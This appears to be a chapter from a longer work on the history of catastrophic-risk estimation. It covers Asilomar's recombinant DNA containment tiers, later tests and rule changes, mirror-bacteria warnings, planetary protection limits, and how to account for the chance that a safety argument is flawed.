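The meeting the signatories had called for ran from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with 155 participants, 21 of them journalists. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues describe how small groups of specialists prepared recommendations in advance, each for DNA from one kind of source: bacteria and their plasmids, animal viruses, or animals and other complex organisms. At the end of the third day, the organisers drafted a statement. The participants debated it section by section in the final session and voted by show of hands.

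*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), published that June, set out two principles. Every experimenter should plan containment as part of the experiment, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew how likely the feared dangers were, so the risks were hard to estimate accurately and the estimates would be "intuitive at first". They needed a ranking of experiments from less to more worrying, and a set of barriers ranked in the same order.

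| Level | Physical barriers | Host and vector | An experiment at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Existing ones | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | Also no pipetting by mouth, restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that makes fine droplets | The safest available | Putting fragments of frog DNA into *E. coli* |
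| Moderate | Also gloves, filtered vacuum lines, and air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards | Strains much less able to multiply outside the laboratory | Putting random fragments of monkey DNA into *E. coli* |
| High | Also air locks, a change of clothes, a shower on leaving, and treatment of exhaust air and waste | Tested strains whose growth is confined to the laboratory | Giving a highly virulent human pathogen resistance to another antibiotic |

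Hospitals and virus laboratories had long used physical barriers against known germs, and the organisers adapted the containment levels in their draft from National Cancer Institute standards. Some AI developers have since borrowed this tiered approach, with stronger safeguards for more capable systems.

The new biological barriers were a host with growth requirements so strict that it could not survive in nature, and a vector that could not move between bacteria and could grow only in its intended host. Participants held unscheduled workshops during the meeting to design such strains. They expected the strains to make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude", but nobody had finished building one. Under the new rules, Berg's 1971 experiment would have needed moderate containment and a disabled host that did not yet exist, so the pause continued in practice for work like his.

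### The evidence behind the ranking

The specialists ranked experiments mostly by analogy. If two species of bacteria already exchanged genes in nature, they reasoned, joining their DNA in a laboratory made nothing new, and minimal containment was enough. This resembles the cosmic-ray argument, except that nobody counted the natural exchanges or used them to calculate a bound on the risk.

For animal DNA, the ranking depended on how closely related the animal was to humans. The chromosomes of warm-blooded animals, especially monkeys and apes, were more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people, so monkey DNA ranked a level above frog DNA. Berg and colleagues called this judgement "a priori" and described random fragments of animal DNA as the hardest case to assess. Experimenters could move a fragment to a lower level if they had purified it and could show what it did.

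There was almost no evidence on the most important questions. Little was known about how long laboratory bacteria survived outside the lab, and even less about whether a foreign gene would help or hinder them. The *Provisional Statement of the Conference Proceedings*, the draft that participants voted on, ends with a list of open questions. The first is whether bacteria could use animal genes at all, since much of the danger would disappear if they couldn't.

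There was so little evidence that the ranking could change without any new data. The draft allowed experiments likely to produce a toxin-making organism at the highest level of containment. The published version put work with DNA containing toxin genes on a short list of experiments that nobody should do yet. The others were work with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

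In principle, matching barriers to risk leaves about the same small danger in every permitted experiment, but the summary statement does not specify how small. The only indication of an acceptable limit is the deferred experiments, which the organisers judged too dangerous even with the best available barriers.

### What containment can bound

Containment puts an upper bound on the chance of an epidemic without requiring an estimate of how dangerous the organism is, an advantage the organisers did not put into numbers. Suppose that a given laboratory and host strain together let an organism become established outside in one experiment in 100 million. Even if the organism were then certain to start an epidemic, the chance of an epidemic could not exceed one in 100 million for one experiment, or one in 100,000 for a thousand.

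The bound is only as reliable as the estimate of how likely the strain is to escape. Biologists can measure this without creating the hazard, by releasing a harmless version of the strain or feeding it to volunteers. Berg and colleagues insisted that researchers test disabled strains rigorously before relying on them.

Physical barriers have also failed repeatedly. Pollack and Cobb report that American laboratories had 11 accidental infections with dangerous pathogens between 2004 and 2010, and that in 2012 laboratories working with the most dangerous ones had more than two possible releases or losses a week. In 2014, 84 workers at the Centers for Disease Control, the US public health agency, may have been exposed to live anthrax because someone sent out the wrong samples. Most such incidents harm nobody, but they are common enough to show that physical barriers alone cannot achieve odds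 of one in 100 million.

The scheme is weakest when a risk is underestimated. An experiment that looks harmless gets only lab coats and disinfectant, which would do little to stop a dangerous organism from escaping. The organisers tried to allow for this by setting strict standards at first and planning to relax them as knowledge improved. They also warned that no classification could anticipate every situation, and made each investigator responsible for deciding whether an experiment needed more containment than its category required.

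Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments in thirty years without a documented hazard to public health. For 300 million experiments, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of one in 100 million on the chance of such a hazard per experiment. But these experiments were overwhelmingly routine, so the bound does not apply to cloning a toxin gene in a vigorous strain, which the rules were designed to prevent.

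### Criticism of the organisers

Most of the people who set the rules wanted to do the experiments. The organisers invited people chosen by the session chairmen, researchers who were using recombinant DNA or thinking about it, and experts with relevant knowledge. Critics objected that scientists were making policy on a matter of public concern. During the pause, Stanford was also seeking a patent on the method, and Cohen had to defend this to colleagues.

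Berg answered that the scientists had raised the alarm themselves, even though this held back their own work somewhat, and had let reporters watch them argue. He thought this had won the public's trust and headed off restrictive laws. His answer is reasonable on the charge of secrecy but less convincing on the charge of self-interest, because he also wrote that the participants had a stake in moving the science forward and in not leaving others to set the rules. People with a stake can still make good judgements, but there was so little evidence that everyone had to rely on judgement.

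Critics also complained that the meeting ignored biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. One session covered ethical and legal concerns, but the recommendations dealt only with accidents. Berg replied that in 1975 these possibilities were far off, that three days were barely enough for the immediate hazards, and that the participants expected to deal with other issues "as they became imminent and estimable". His points about remoteness and lack of time are stronger than his point about waiting until risks were estimable, since nobody could estimate the accident risk either.

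The omission matters because containment protects against a careless experimenter but not against a hostile one, who would choose a robust strain and leave out the barriers. The rules also cover only how to do an experiment, so they leave aside whether it was needed, the question in Pollack and Sambrook's unsent letter. Pollack and Cobb make the same criticism of the later pause on research that made bird flu more transmissible, saying the concerns were again purely technical.

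### Mirror life

Since 2024, a group that includes several leading synthetic biologists has argued that containment would not be enough for one organism, a mirror bacterium. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have everything reversed. None exists, and evolution could not produce one because it would have to flip all the molecules at once. The reassurance that the Asilomar specialists drew from natural gene exchange therefore does not apply to mirror bacteria.

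In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria, warned against them in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They argued that the immune system, which normally clears the bacteria that often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, might fail to clear mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by molecular shape, and in experiments mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Outside the body, the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could still feed, because some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, and *E. coli* can grow on those alone.

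The group described the likelihood in words, writing that mirror bacteria would "likely" evade many immune defences and that making one was "likely at least a decade away". They wrote that they "cannot rule out" the worst outcome, lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. That phrase means only that they had found no argument strong enough to exclude this outcome, and it is neither an estimate of its probability nor an upper bound.

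"Confronting risks of mirror life," a 2024 paper in *Science*, rejects both kinds of barrier that the Asilomar meeting adopted. Engineers could make mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, which is a modern version of the disabled host. But the bacteria might evolve a way around that dependence, and once a safe version existed, someone else could remove the safeguards comparatively easily. Physical containment can fail because laboratories have accidents. Mirror antibiotics might protect some people and crops, but nobody could spread them through every ecosystem.

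A bound of one escape in 100 million experiments might be tolerable for a bacterium that causes a local outbreak. It is much harder to accept for mirror organisms, partly because a single escape could be permanent and worldwide, and partly because the bound would not cover people who deliberately removed the barriers. Adamala and colleagues also judged the benefits small, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living cell. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even contained ones, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Asilomar allowed most work to proceed with precautions, whereas this recommendation would require anyone who wants to create mirror organisms to make the case for safety first.

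Some scientists find this premature. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, asked several experts, including Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell. Robinson said that a working mirror bacterium would be an enormous leap from anything yet achieved, and that nobody knew whether one could survive or compete outside controlled conditions. Another expert did not take the threat seriously at all, because no one had come close to making mirror life.

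These objections concern both the probability that anyone will make a mirror bacterium and the probability that it would do great harm if they did. The group behind the warning largely agrees that the technology is distant, and sees the delay as a chance to act before anyone has invested in the work. The second probability is more uncertain, partly because of food. One of the scientists behind the warning told SciTechDaily that there was "a real possibility" that mirror bacteria would struggle to find enough to eat, though they might later evolve the ability to use ordinary food. According to the news site kz24.news, British government advisers said that reversed molecules could help a bacterium hide from the immune system but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells.

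In February 2025, scientists returned to Asilomar to mark fifty years since the first meeting and discussed mirror life, among other subjects. Slides from a talk that April, published by the National Academies (2025), said that mirror bacteria were 10 to 30 years away and "could plausibly pose unprecedented risk". The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* estimates the cost at about half a billion dollars. The time and cost therefore have numerical estimates, but the chance of catastrophe is still expressed only in words like "plausibly".

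Adamala and colleagues suggested testing how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. Such tests could check parts of the argument without anyone building a mirror bacterium.

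## Estimating and testing each step after Asilomar

Containment acted on one event, the escape of an altered organism. An escaped bacterium would still have to do several other things before it could start an epidemic. After 1975, geneticists began to list them and ask how likely each one was. Robin Holliday, a British geneticist, took this approach in a 1977 *New Scientist* article called "Should genetic engineers be contained?" A chain of this kind has roughly six steps:

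1. A bacterium carrying foreign DNA escapes from the laboratory.
2. It survives outside, most likely in somebody's gut.
3. If it is too feeble to last there, it passes the foreign gene to a bacterium that can.
4. The cell expresses the gene, meaning that it makes the protein the gene codes for.
5. The protein does harm in the quantity that the bacteria produce.
6. The bacteria spread to other people.

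The Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), written for the US Congress, presents a similar chain as a flow chart with a probability at each step. The probability of the final harm is all of them multiplied together. With three steps A, B and C, this is

P(disaster) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps quickly produces a very small number. If each of the six steps has a chance of one in 100, the chance of an epidemic is one in a trillion. Errors multiply too, so if every step is really ten times likelier than the analyst thought, the estimate is too low by a factor of a million.

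It is more reliable to reason that a disaster cannot be more likely than the least likely step it requires. A low chance of escape therefore limits the danger, just as a low chance at any other essential step would. This is a good reason to test one step thoroughly instead of guessing at all six, and the trials of whether AI systems help novices with laboratory biology follow the same logic.

### Where the multiplication goes wrong

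Analysts can easily forget the words "given A" in the formula. An analyst who estimates each step separately and multiplies the results has assumed that the steps are independent.

Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can understate a risk when the steps share a cause, such as antibiotic use. Biologists often build an antibiotic-resistance gene into a plasmid so that they can kill the bacteria that didn't take it up. Suppose an escaped strain carrying such a plasmid has a one in 1,000 chance of establishing itself in an exposed person and a one in 1,000 chance of keeping the plasmid. Multiplying gives one in a million. But suppose both happen almost only in people taking the antibiotic, who make up one in 1,000 of those exposed, and are nearly certain in them, because the drug kills competing bacteria and any cells of the strain that lose the plasmid. The true chance is then about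 one in 1,000, which is 1,000 times the product.

Eli Lilly kept employees who were taking antibiotics out of areas where recombinant DNA work was under way until five days after their last dose.

An analyst who leaves out a necessary step will overstate the danger, because multiplying by that step's probability would have lowered the estimate. Leaving out a whole route to disaster understates the danger, because the chances of separate routes add up. For example, if the only route considered requires a weak laboratory strain to survive in the gut, the estimate will be reassuring. But it will miss the chance that the strain passes on its plasmid before dying, which it could do without surviving for long.

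The estimate for escape also assumes that people follow the rules. By 1981 the American authorities knew of three violations. In one, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid before officials had certified it as safe, then repeated the work with a certified one. None of the three endangered anyone's health.

### The British scheme

Britain made the chain part of its regulations. Its Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which included scientists, employers and trade unionists, reviewed every proposed experiment. At first it set containment levels mainly by how closely the organism supplying the DNA was related to humans, much as the specialists at Asilomar had. In November 1978 it published a different method in *Nature*, based on an idea from the biologist Sydney Brenner.

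Russell (1984), in *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*, describes the three numbers that a laboratory's safety committee had to supply:

- an access factor, for the chance that escaped organisms would enter a human body and reach susceptible tissue;
- an expression factor, for the chance that the foreign gene would produce its protein;
- a damage factor, for the chance that the protein would cause physical harm.

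The group asked only for approximate orders of magnitude, and its technical panel checked them before setting a containment level. The three factors cover entry to the body, expression and harm, but not spread between people.

Under the new method, containment requirements fell for many researchers because they wanted only to copy a piece of DNA and study it, which gave their work a low expression factor. Companies usually wanted the protein itself, so the method treated them more strictly. This was sensible, since bacteria designed to make a foreign protein are more likely to make it than bacteria that received the gene by accident.

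Nobody had data for most of the factors. *Nature* examined the method and found that different assessors gave the same experiments markedly different scores but put them in remarkably similar order. The scores were therefore poor estimates of probability but fairly good rankings. A ranking is enough to decide which experiment should get the better laboratory, but it cannot show whether any of the experiments is safe.

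Later experience also raised doubts about the ranking. The University of York now tells its researchers that the Brenner scheme is no longer sufficient, because in many cases it did not reliably indicate the containment an experiment needed. The scheme was designed to show whether adding a gene made a host strain more hazardous, and it worked poorly as genetic modifications became more complex.

### Insulin-producing bacteria

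An analyst without good probability estimates can set every probability to one and ask how bad the result would be. In April 1980 a workshop organised by the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases did this for bacteria carrying the human insulin gene, after newspapers had suggested that the bacteria might colonise people and upset their hormones.

The participants assumed that the bacteria had escaped, that somebody had swallowed them, and that they had settled permanently in the gut. They then worked out how much insulin the person would absorb:

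- *E. coli* makes up about 1% of the bacteria in the intestine, and they assumed that the engineered strain had replaced all of it.
- They assumed that 30% of all the protein these bacteria made was proinsulin, the molecule from which the body makes insulin. They considered this highly unlikely.
- On these assumptions the bacteria would make 30 micrograms of proinsulin, equivalent to 0.6 units of insulin.
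- The gut absorbs proteins very poorly, but they assumed that all of it reached the blood.

A person makes 25 to 30 units of insulin a day, so the bacteria would add

0.6 ÷ 25 = 2.4%

at most. The body would not notice. Similar calculations for several other hormones gave changes of less than 10%.

These were worst-case assumptions, like those in the 1946 ignition report. But the participants considered only one kind of harm, insulin acting as a hormone, so the calculation doesn't cover others, such as an immune reaction to a human protein made by bacteria.

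The method did not rule out harm from interferon, a protein that doctors were then testing against cancer. The same assumptions gave an exposure of about 70 micrograms, the maximum daily dose in cancer treatment at the time. Nobody knew the long-term effects of such exposure. The Office of Technology Assessment expected researchers to monitor experiments with high-producing strains if anyone managed to develop any.

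### Whether K-12 could cause an epidemic

Most experiments used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that biologists had grown in laboratories for decades. Much of the risk therefore depended on whether K-12 could live in people, pass on its plasmids, or turn into a dangerous strain.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of American medical research, began planning tests in the summer of 1975. The Naval Biosciences Laboratory staged accidental spills. Researchers at the University of Michigan measured how long disabled strains survived in mice and in cultures that imitated the mouse gut, while a team at Tufts University tested them in mice and human volunteers. University of Texas researchers studied whether the bacteria could get through sewage treatment. Spending on these contracts peaked in 1978 at just over half a million dollars.

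In June 1977, 45 experts in infectious diseases and microbiology met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess what was known about K-12. The organisers deliberately included people who did not use recombinant DNA. They reached three conclusions:

1. K-12 does not flourish in the human intestine.
2. Nobody had shown that the kind of plasmid the American rules allowed could spread from K-12 to other *E. coli* in the gut.
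3. Researchers had not been able to make K-12 harmful, even when they used standard genetic techniques to give it genes known to help bacteria cause disease.

The last of these was the most impressive, because people had tried to create the hazard, using genes chosen for the purpose, and had failed. Random fragments of animal DNA would be much less likely to create it. Experts in infectious disease explained that a microbe needs many properties working together to cause illness, and that a single added piece of DNA is unlikely to supply them all.

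The conclusion about plasmids was weaker, because it was only that nobody had seen the transfer happen. It was also the most important one for the route in which K-12 dies but its plasmid survives.

The meeting's chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, summarised it in a letter to the director of NIH. The letter gave the impression that K-12 could not cause harm, and early reports stressed the participants' unanimity. Scientists abroad soon read the letter, and American scientists used it to lobby against the bills then before Congress to regulate the research. Several participants objected that Gorbach had exaggerated the agreement and extended it to questions on which there was too little evidence.

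Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on NIH's advisory committee on recombinant DNA, later criticised the letter's argument on two grounds, according to Russell's summary. It compared K-12 with kinds of *E. coli* already known to cause disease, which left out the possibility of a new kind. It also left open whether an escaped K-12 could pass its foreign genes to the bacteria that normally live in the gut.

### Polyoma virus in mice and hamsters

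The Falmouth meeting dealt with bacteria that might cause disease themselves. Berg's abandoned experiment had raised another fear, that harmless bacteria might carry the DNA of a tumour virus into people. Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tested this in animals by building such bacteria with DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice and causes tumours in hamsters. They joined the viral DNA to plasmids, put the plasmids into *E. coli* K-12, and published the results in *Science* in 1979.

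Researchers intended the polyoma test as a worst case because polyoma was the most infective tumour virus known for hamsters. If it could not cause disease from inside *E. coli*, other tumour viruses probably couldn't either.

To interpret a negative result, the experimenters also needed to know how dangerous the same DNA was without the bacteria. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) reports separate measurements of this. The table combines the two sets of experiments.

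| What the animals received | Result |
|---|---|
| Whole virus, by injection | Infected mice 10,000 to 100,000 times more efficiently than the bare DNA |
| Bare viral DNA, by injection | Infected mice, with an average infective dose between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a microgram |
| Bare viral DNA, by mouth, in microgram quantities | No infections |
| Viral DNA inside *E. coli* K-12 | No tumours |
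| Free DNA made by joining the virus to a plasmid | Some combinations caused infections |

Removing the virus's protein coat makes its DNA at least 10,000 times less infectious. The DNA is also safer to swallow than to inject. A microgram had no effect by mouth, though it is 1,000 to 10,000 times the dose that infects a mouse by injection.

The infections from free DNA made the bacterial result more convincing. They showed that the viral DNA could still cause infection after being joined to a plasmid, so damage to the DNA could not fully explain why the bacteria were harmless. The bacteria prevented infection, apparently by keeping the DNA from reaching the animal's cells in an infectious form.

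An animal experiment can put a tighter bound on a small probability than the number of animals suggests. Suppose 100 mice each swallow a billion bacteria and none becomes infected. By the rule of three, the risk to a mouse that swallows this dose could still be as high as 3%. But if each bacterium has an independent chance of starting an infection, the experiment amounts to 100 billion trials and the bound is 3 in 100 billion per bacterium, so someone who accidentally swallowed a few thousand would be at very little risk.

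The Office of Technology Assessment overstated the case by claiming that "just a few molecules" of the viral DNA cause tumours when injected. That claim is hard to reconcile with the measured doses. Polyoma's DNA is about 5,300 base pairs long, so even a ten-thousandth of a microgram contains roughly 17 million molecules.

Most specialists accepted that the result applied to tumour viruses in general. Sceptics replied that there might be something special about polyoma, and NIH's advisory committee heard a proposal to repeat the work with several other viruses. It was hard to decide how many would be enough, because some people were satisfied with one carefully chosen virus while others would have doubted the conclusion after ten. Polyoma's infectiousness was a reason to choose it, but it did not prove that every other virus would behave the same way inside a bacterium.

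### How NIH relaxed its rules

In 1976 NIH turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines that everyone it funded had to follow. They banned some experiments and set physical and biological containment for the others. In September 1977, three months after Falmouth, NIH's advisory committee proposed looser rules, mostly because it had more confidence in K-12.

In January 1978, NIH and the European Molecular Biology Organisation held a meeting of virus specialists at Ascot, England. Only five of them were working with recombinant DNA. The specialists considered a case in which viral DNA had already got into ordinary gut bacteria and spread widely. They concluded that the DNA might reach human cells, but that bacteria lack the enzymes needed to build an infectious virus. Experiments with viral DNA in bacteria therefore needed no stricter containment, in their view, than work with the virus itself.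 Critics said that bacteria would still give viruses a new way to travel, though there was no evidence that a virus could easily escape from a bacterium and infect anyone.

NIH's next proposal, published in 1978, was looser than the 1977 one. NIH pointed out that other countries allowed some experiments that the American rules banned, but it didn't mention countries whose rules were stricter. The revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979.

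Rowe, one of the polyoma experimenters and a member of the advisory committee, then led a campaign to exempt most K-12 experiments altogether. The committee voted in favour by ten to four, with most of its members absent. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist, objected, although he supported looser rules. The National Library of Medicine records that he first agreed to the voluntary pause but later came to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless. He made two good points about Rowe's evidence. Much of it concerned specially weakened strains, while the exemption would also cover hardier ones. NIH had also used much of the same data to justify the 1978 relaxation, so those data could not justify lowering the estimated risk again.

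NIH's director refused the exemption but accepted lower containment levels. The rest of the system then loosened quickly:

- In January 1980, NIH stopped requiring institutions to send it a certificate for each K-12 experiment, which accounted for about 80% of all experiments.
- In November 1980 it abolished the certificates for the remaining experiments. Apart from large-scale production, it largely gave up central monitoring and relied on each institution's own safety committee.
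- By 1981 there was still agreement that some experiments, such as putting the genes for known toxins into bacteria, should remain banned.

Researchers soon wanted to test engineered organisms outdoors. The National Academies report that Stanford scientists asked in March 1980 to test genetically altered maize in a field. Cornell followed with tomatoes and tobacco, and researchers at Berkeley applied in September 1982. NIH and the Department of Agriculture approved the first two trials, but neither took place. A field trial releases the organism deliberately, so the chance of escape is one. Any reassurance has to come from the later steps, and the years of work on K-12 in the gut provide almost no evidence about maize.

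### How the consensus formed

Some supporters of looser rules argued that years of work had produced no sign of harm. By the late 1970s more than 250 investigations using the new methods had been published or reported, though few had looked for hazards. Even if each is counted as one trial without harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.2% on the chance of harm per investigation, which would be too high if the harm were an epidemic.

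Others relied on the Asilomar specialists' point about natural gene exchange. Russell replied that nature also produces dangerous microbes, and that people were changing how often gene exchanges happened.

The historian of science Susan Wright later examined the records of the Falmouth and Ascot meetings and an earlier one in Bethesda, Maryland. In her account, the scientists reached agreement partly by narrowing the question. They began with many possible hazards, including harm to laboratory workers, and then concentrated on whether K-12 could cause an epidemic. They had a good answer to that question, which then served as an answer to the wider one. Wright saw this process as political as well as scientific, because the scientists wanted to persuade the public and avoid legislation.

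Her account fits the way people used Gorbach's letter, but the narrowing had a reasonable motive too. An epidemic was the hazard that had alarmed the public, and it would fall on people who had not agreed to any risk. The experts also considered other hazards, in the insulin calculation and the polyoma tests. Researchers then discovered that plant and animal genes are structured differently from bacterial genes, so a bacterium is unlikely to express them by accident. This lowered the estimated danger from random DNA in any bacterium.

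The narrow choice of host is harder to defend, because by 1981 all the experiments on risk had used a single genus of bacterium. Researchers were beginning to use other hosts, including yeast and the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought these might need separate risk assessments.

### Numerical limits on contaminating planets

NIH required any change to its rules to present "no significant risk to health or the environment", but it never stated what probability would count as significant. Space agencies faced a similar biological problem and began by specifying a probability.

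Scientists wanted to avoid carrying microbes to other planets, where these might destroy native life or be mistaken for it. In 1964 the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, recommended that a craft landing on a planet should have less than a one in 10,000 chance of carrying a single living organism. It later limited the total chance of contaminating a planet during the period of its biological exploration to one in 1,000, shared among all missions. Both numbers were limits on acceptable risk, chosen to protect the search for life.

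Carl Sagan, an astronomer, and Sidney Coleman, a physicist, had set out a chain of steps that turned such a limit into instructions for engineers. They multiplied the number of microbes on a craft by the chances that each would survive the journey, reach the planet, get out of the craft and grow. Suppose the limit for a mission is one in 10,000, and each microbe has a one in a million chance of getting through all the steps. The craft may then carry

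(1 ÷ 10,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 1,000,000) = 100 microbes

Engineers can count microbes on a spacecraft and kill them with heat, as NASA did with its two Viking landers before they went to Mars in 1975. The chance that a microbe would grow on Mars was much harder to estimate, and experts' figures differed by many powers of ten. The number of microbes allowed changes by the same factor as this estimate, so the limit could look precise while depending on the least certain step.

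In 1984 COSPAR largely replaced these calculations with categories based on the destination and the type of mission. A Mars lander that isn't looking for life may now carry up to 300,000 heat-resistant bacterial spores, roughly what a Viking lander carried before NASA sterilized it with heat. The spore limit is easy to check, but unlike the earlier calculations, it doesn't specify the chance of contamination it permits.

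The probability limit remained in place for missions to Jupiter's moon Europa, which probably has an ocean under its ice. Each mission must have less than a one in 10,000 chance of contaminating that ocean. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council advised against multiplying estimates in this way for icy moons unless data firmly established each factor's value and showed that the factors were independent. It proposed a series of yes-or-no questions instead, such as whether the destination has liquid water. A firm "no" to any one of them would settle the matter. NASA still applied the one in 10,000 limit to Europa Clipper, launched in 2024.

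To protect the Earth from possible harm by rocks brought back from Mars, a panel of the European Science Foundation recommended in 2012 that the chance of releasing even one unsterilised particle of 0.01 micrometres or more should be below one in a million. A particle of 0.01 micrometres is smaller than most viruses. As with laboratory containment, the limit applies to release, so nobody has to estimate the odds that Mars has life or that such life could infect anything on Earth.

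Engineers test seals, containers and heat shields separately and combine the results, because they cannot fly three million capsules to show that a mission meets the limit. Here too the steps may depend on each other, since a tiny meteoroid that damages the heat shield could also damage the container behind it. NASA and the European Space Agency planned several nested containers, a way of sterilising or sealing off any Martian dust on the outside, and a capsule built to survive hitting the ground without a parachute.

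In early 2026 the US Congress stopped funding NASA's existing Mars sample-return programme. China plans to launch its own mission, Tianwen-3, around 2028 and bring samples back around 2031.

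## The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Each reassuring result in these episodes came from an argument, and an argument can contain an unnoticed mistake. Kent made this point about strangelets in 2000, when he wrote that a bound can be no more reliable than the assumptions behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the point into a formula for any claim of very low risk in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which the *Journal of Risk Research* published in 2010.

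Suppose physicists report a one in a billion chance that an experiment will cause a catastrophe. That is the chance if their argument is sound. It doesn't include the chance that they overlooked something, which could easily be larger than one in a billion.

### Adding the chance of a mistake

Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. Then

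P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The first product covers the cases in which the argument is sound, and the second covers **argument failure**. The physicists' report gives only P(X|A). Ord and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. This gives

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

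or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second product. If the physicists had reported one in a trillion, the answer would still be about one in a million.

The same applies to a claim that a disaster is impossible. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, by the legal scholar Johnson (2017), quotes a senior CERN official who told the *New Yorker* that staff should call the probability of an LHC disaster zero rather than very small. Zero may be the right value for P(X|A), but it does not change the second product.

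A mistake in a safety argument can make a risk look too high or too low. When P(X|A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, is close to zero, the mistake is more likely to have made the risk look too low, because almost any other value is higher. Correcting for possible mistakes matters only for very low risks with very high stakes. The correction might turn a 10% risk into 10.001%, which is a negligible change, and an extra one in a million chance of a house fire is too small to justify a study.

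### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The theory is the general account of how the world works, the model applies it to one problem, and the calculation gets a number out of the model. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers take gravity from a theory. They then build a model by choosing which planets to include and measuring where everything is, and finally do the arithmetic. The argument is sound only if all three hold:

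P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

They write "adequate" because a theory can be false and still good enough, as Newton's is for most asteroids.

In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because it left out radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside and which almost nobody could have suspected at the time. Calculation errors can be simpler. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

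Their example of a failed model is the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, which Los Alamos tested on 1 March 1954. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb released 15, almost twice the top of that range. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers understood the nuclear physics, but their model left out the lithium-7 reaction. Their range allowed only for uncertainty about the reactions they had included, so it did not cover this omission. Underestimating the energy from burning air by a similar factor would have more than used up the safety factor of 1.6 in the same laboratory's 1946 ignition report.

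### The odds of losing a Space Shuttle

Two groups can also reach very different figures for the same machine. After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

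The flight record before the Challenger accident could not show which figure was right. Challenger was lost on the twenty-fifth Shuttle flight, and by the rule of three, 24 safe flights give an upper bound of 12.5% on the risk per flight, which is compatible with both figures. By the time NASA retired the Shuttles in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights, or one in 68. One or two losses would be expected at the engineers' odds, while the chance of two or more at the managers' odds would have been less than one in a million.

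The formula shows how little doubt it would have taken to see the danger. Someone who was 99% sure that the managers were right, and otherwise believed the engineers, would have put the risk at

(0.99 × 0.00001) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00011

or about one in 9,000, eleven times the managers' figure.

### How often arguments fail

To estimate P(not A), Ord and colleagues looked for records of mistakes in other work. Journals retract about six in every 100,000 biomedical papers. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. For arithmetic errors, they used several studies of hospitals, where staff have strong reasons to get the numbers right. About 1–2% of drug administrations involved the wrong dose. Physicists probably calculate more reliably and have more time to check, so Ord and colleagues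 suggested a rate of one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

These figures don't measure how often safety reports are wrong. Many retractions are for misconduct, and many flawed papers are never retracted, so the retraction rate could overstate or understate how often papers are wrong. Most of the statistical errors were rounding or copying mistakes, which may not have changed any conclusion. Johnson later used one in 10 as a possible failure rate for the LHC's safety assessment. Johnson described the 11% as a share of articles, but Ord and colleagues give it as a share of results.

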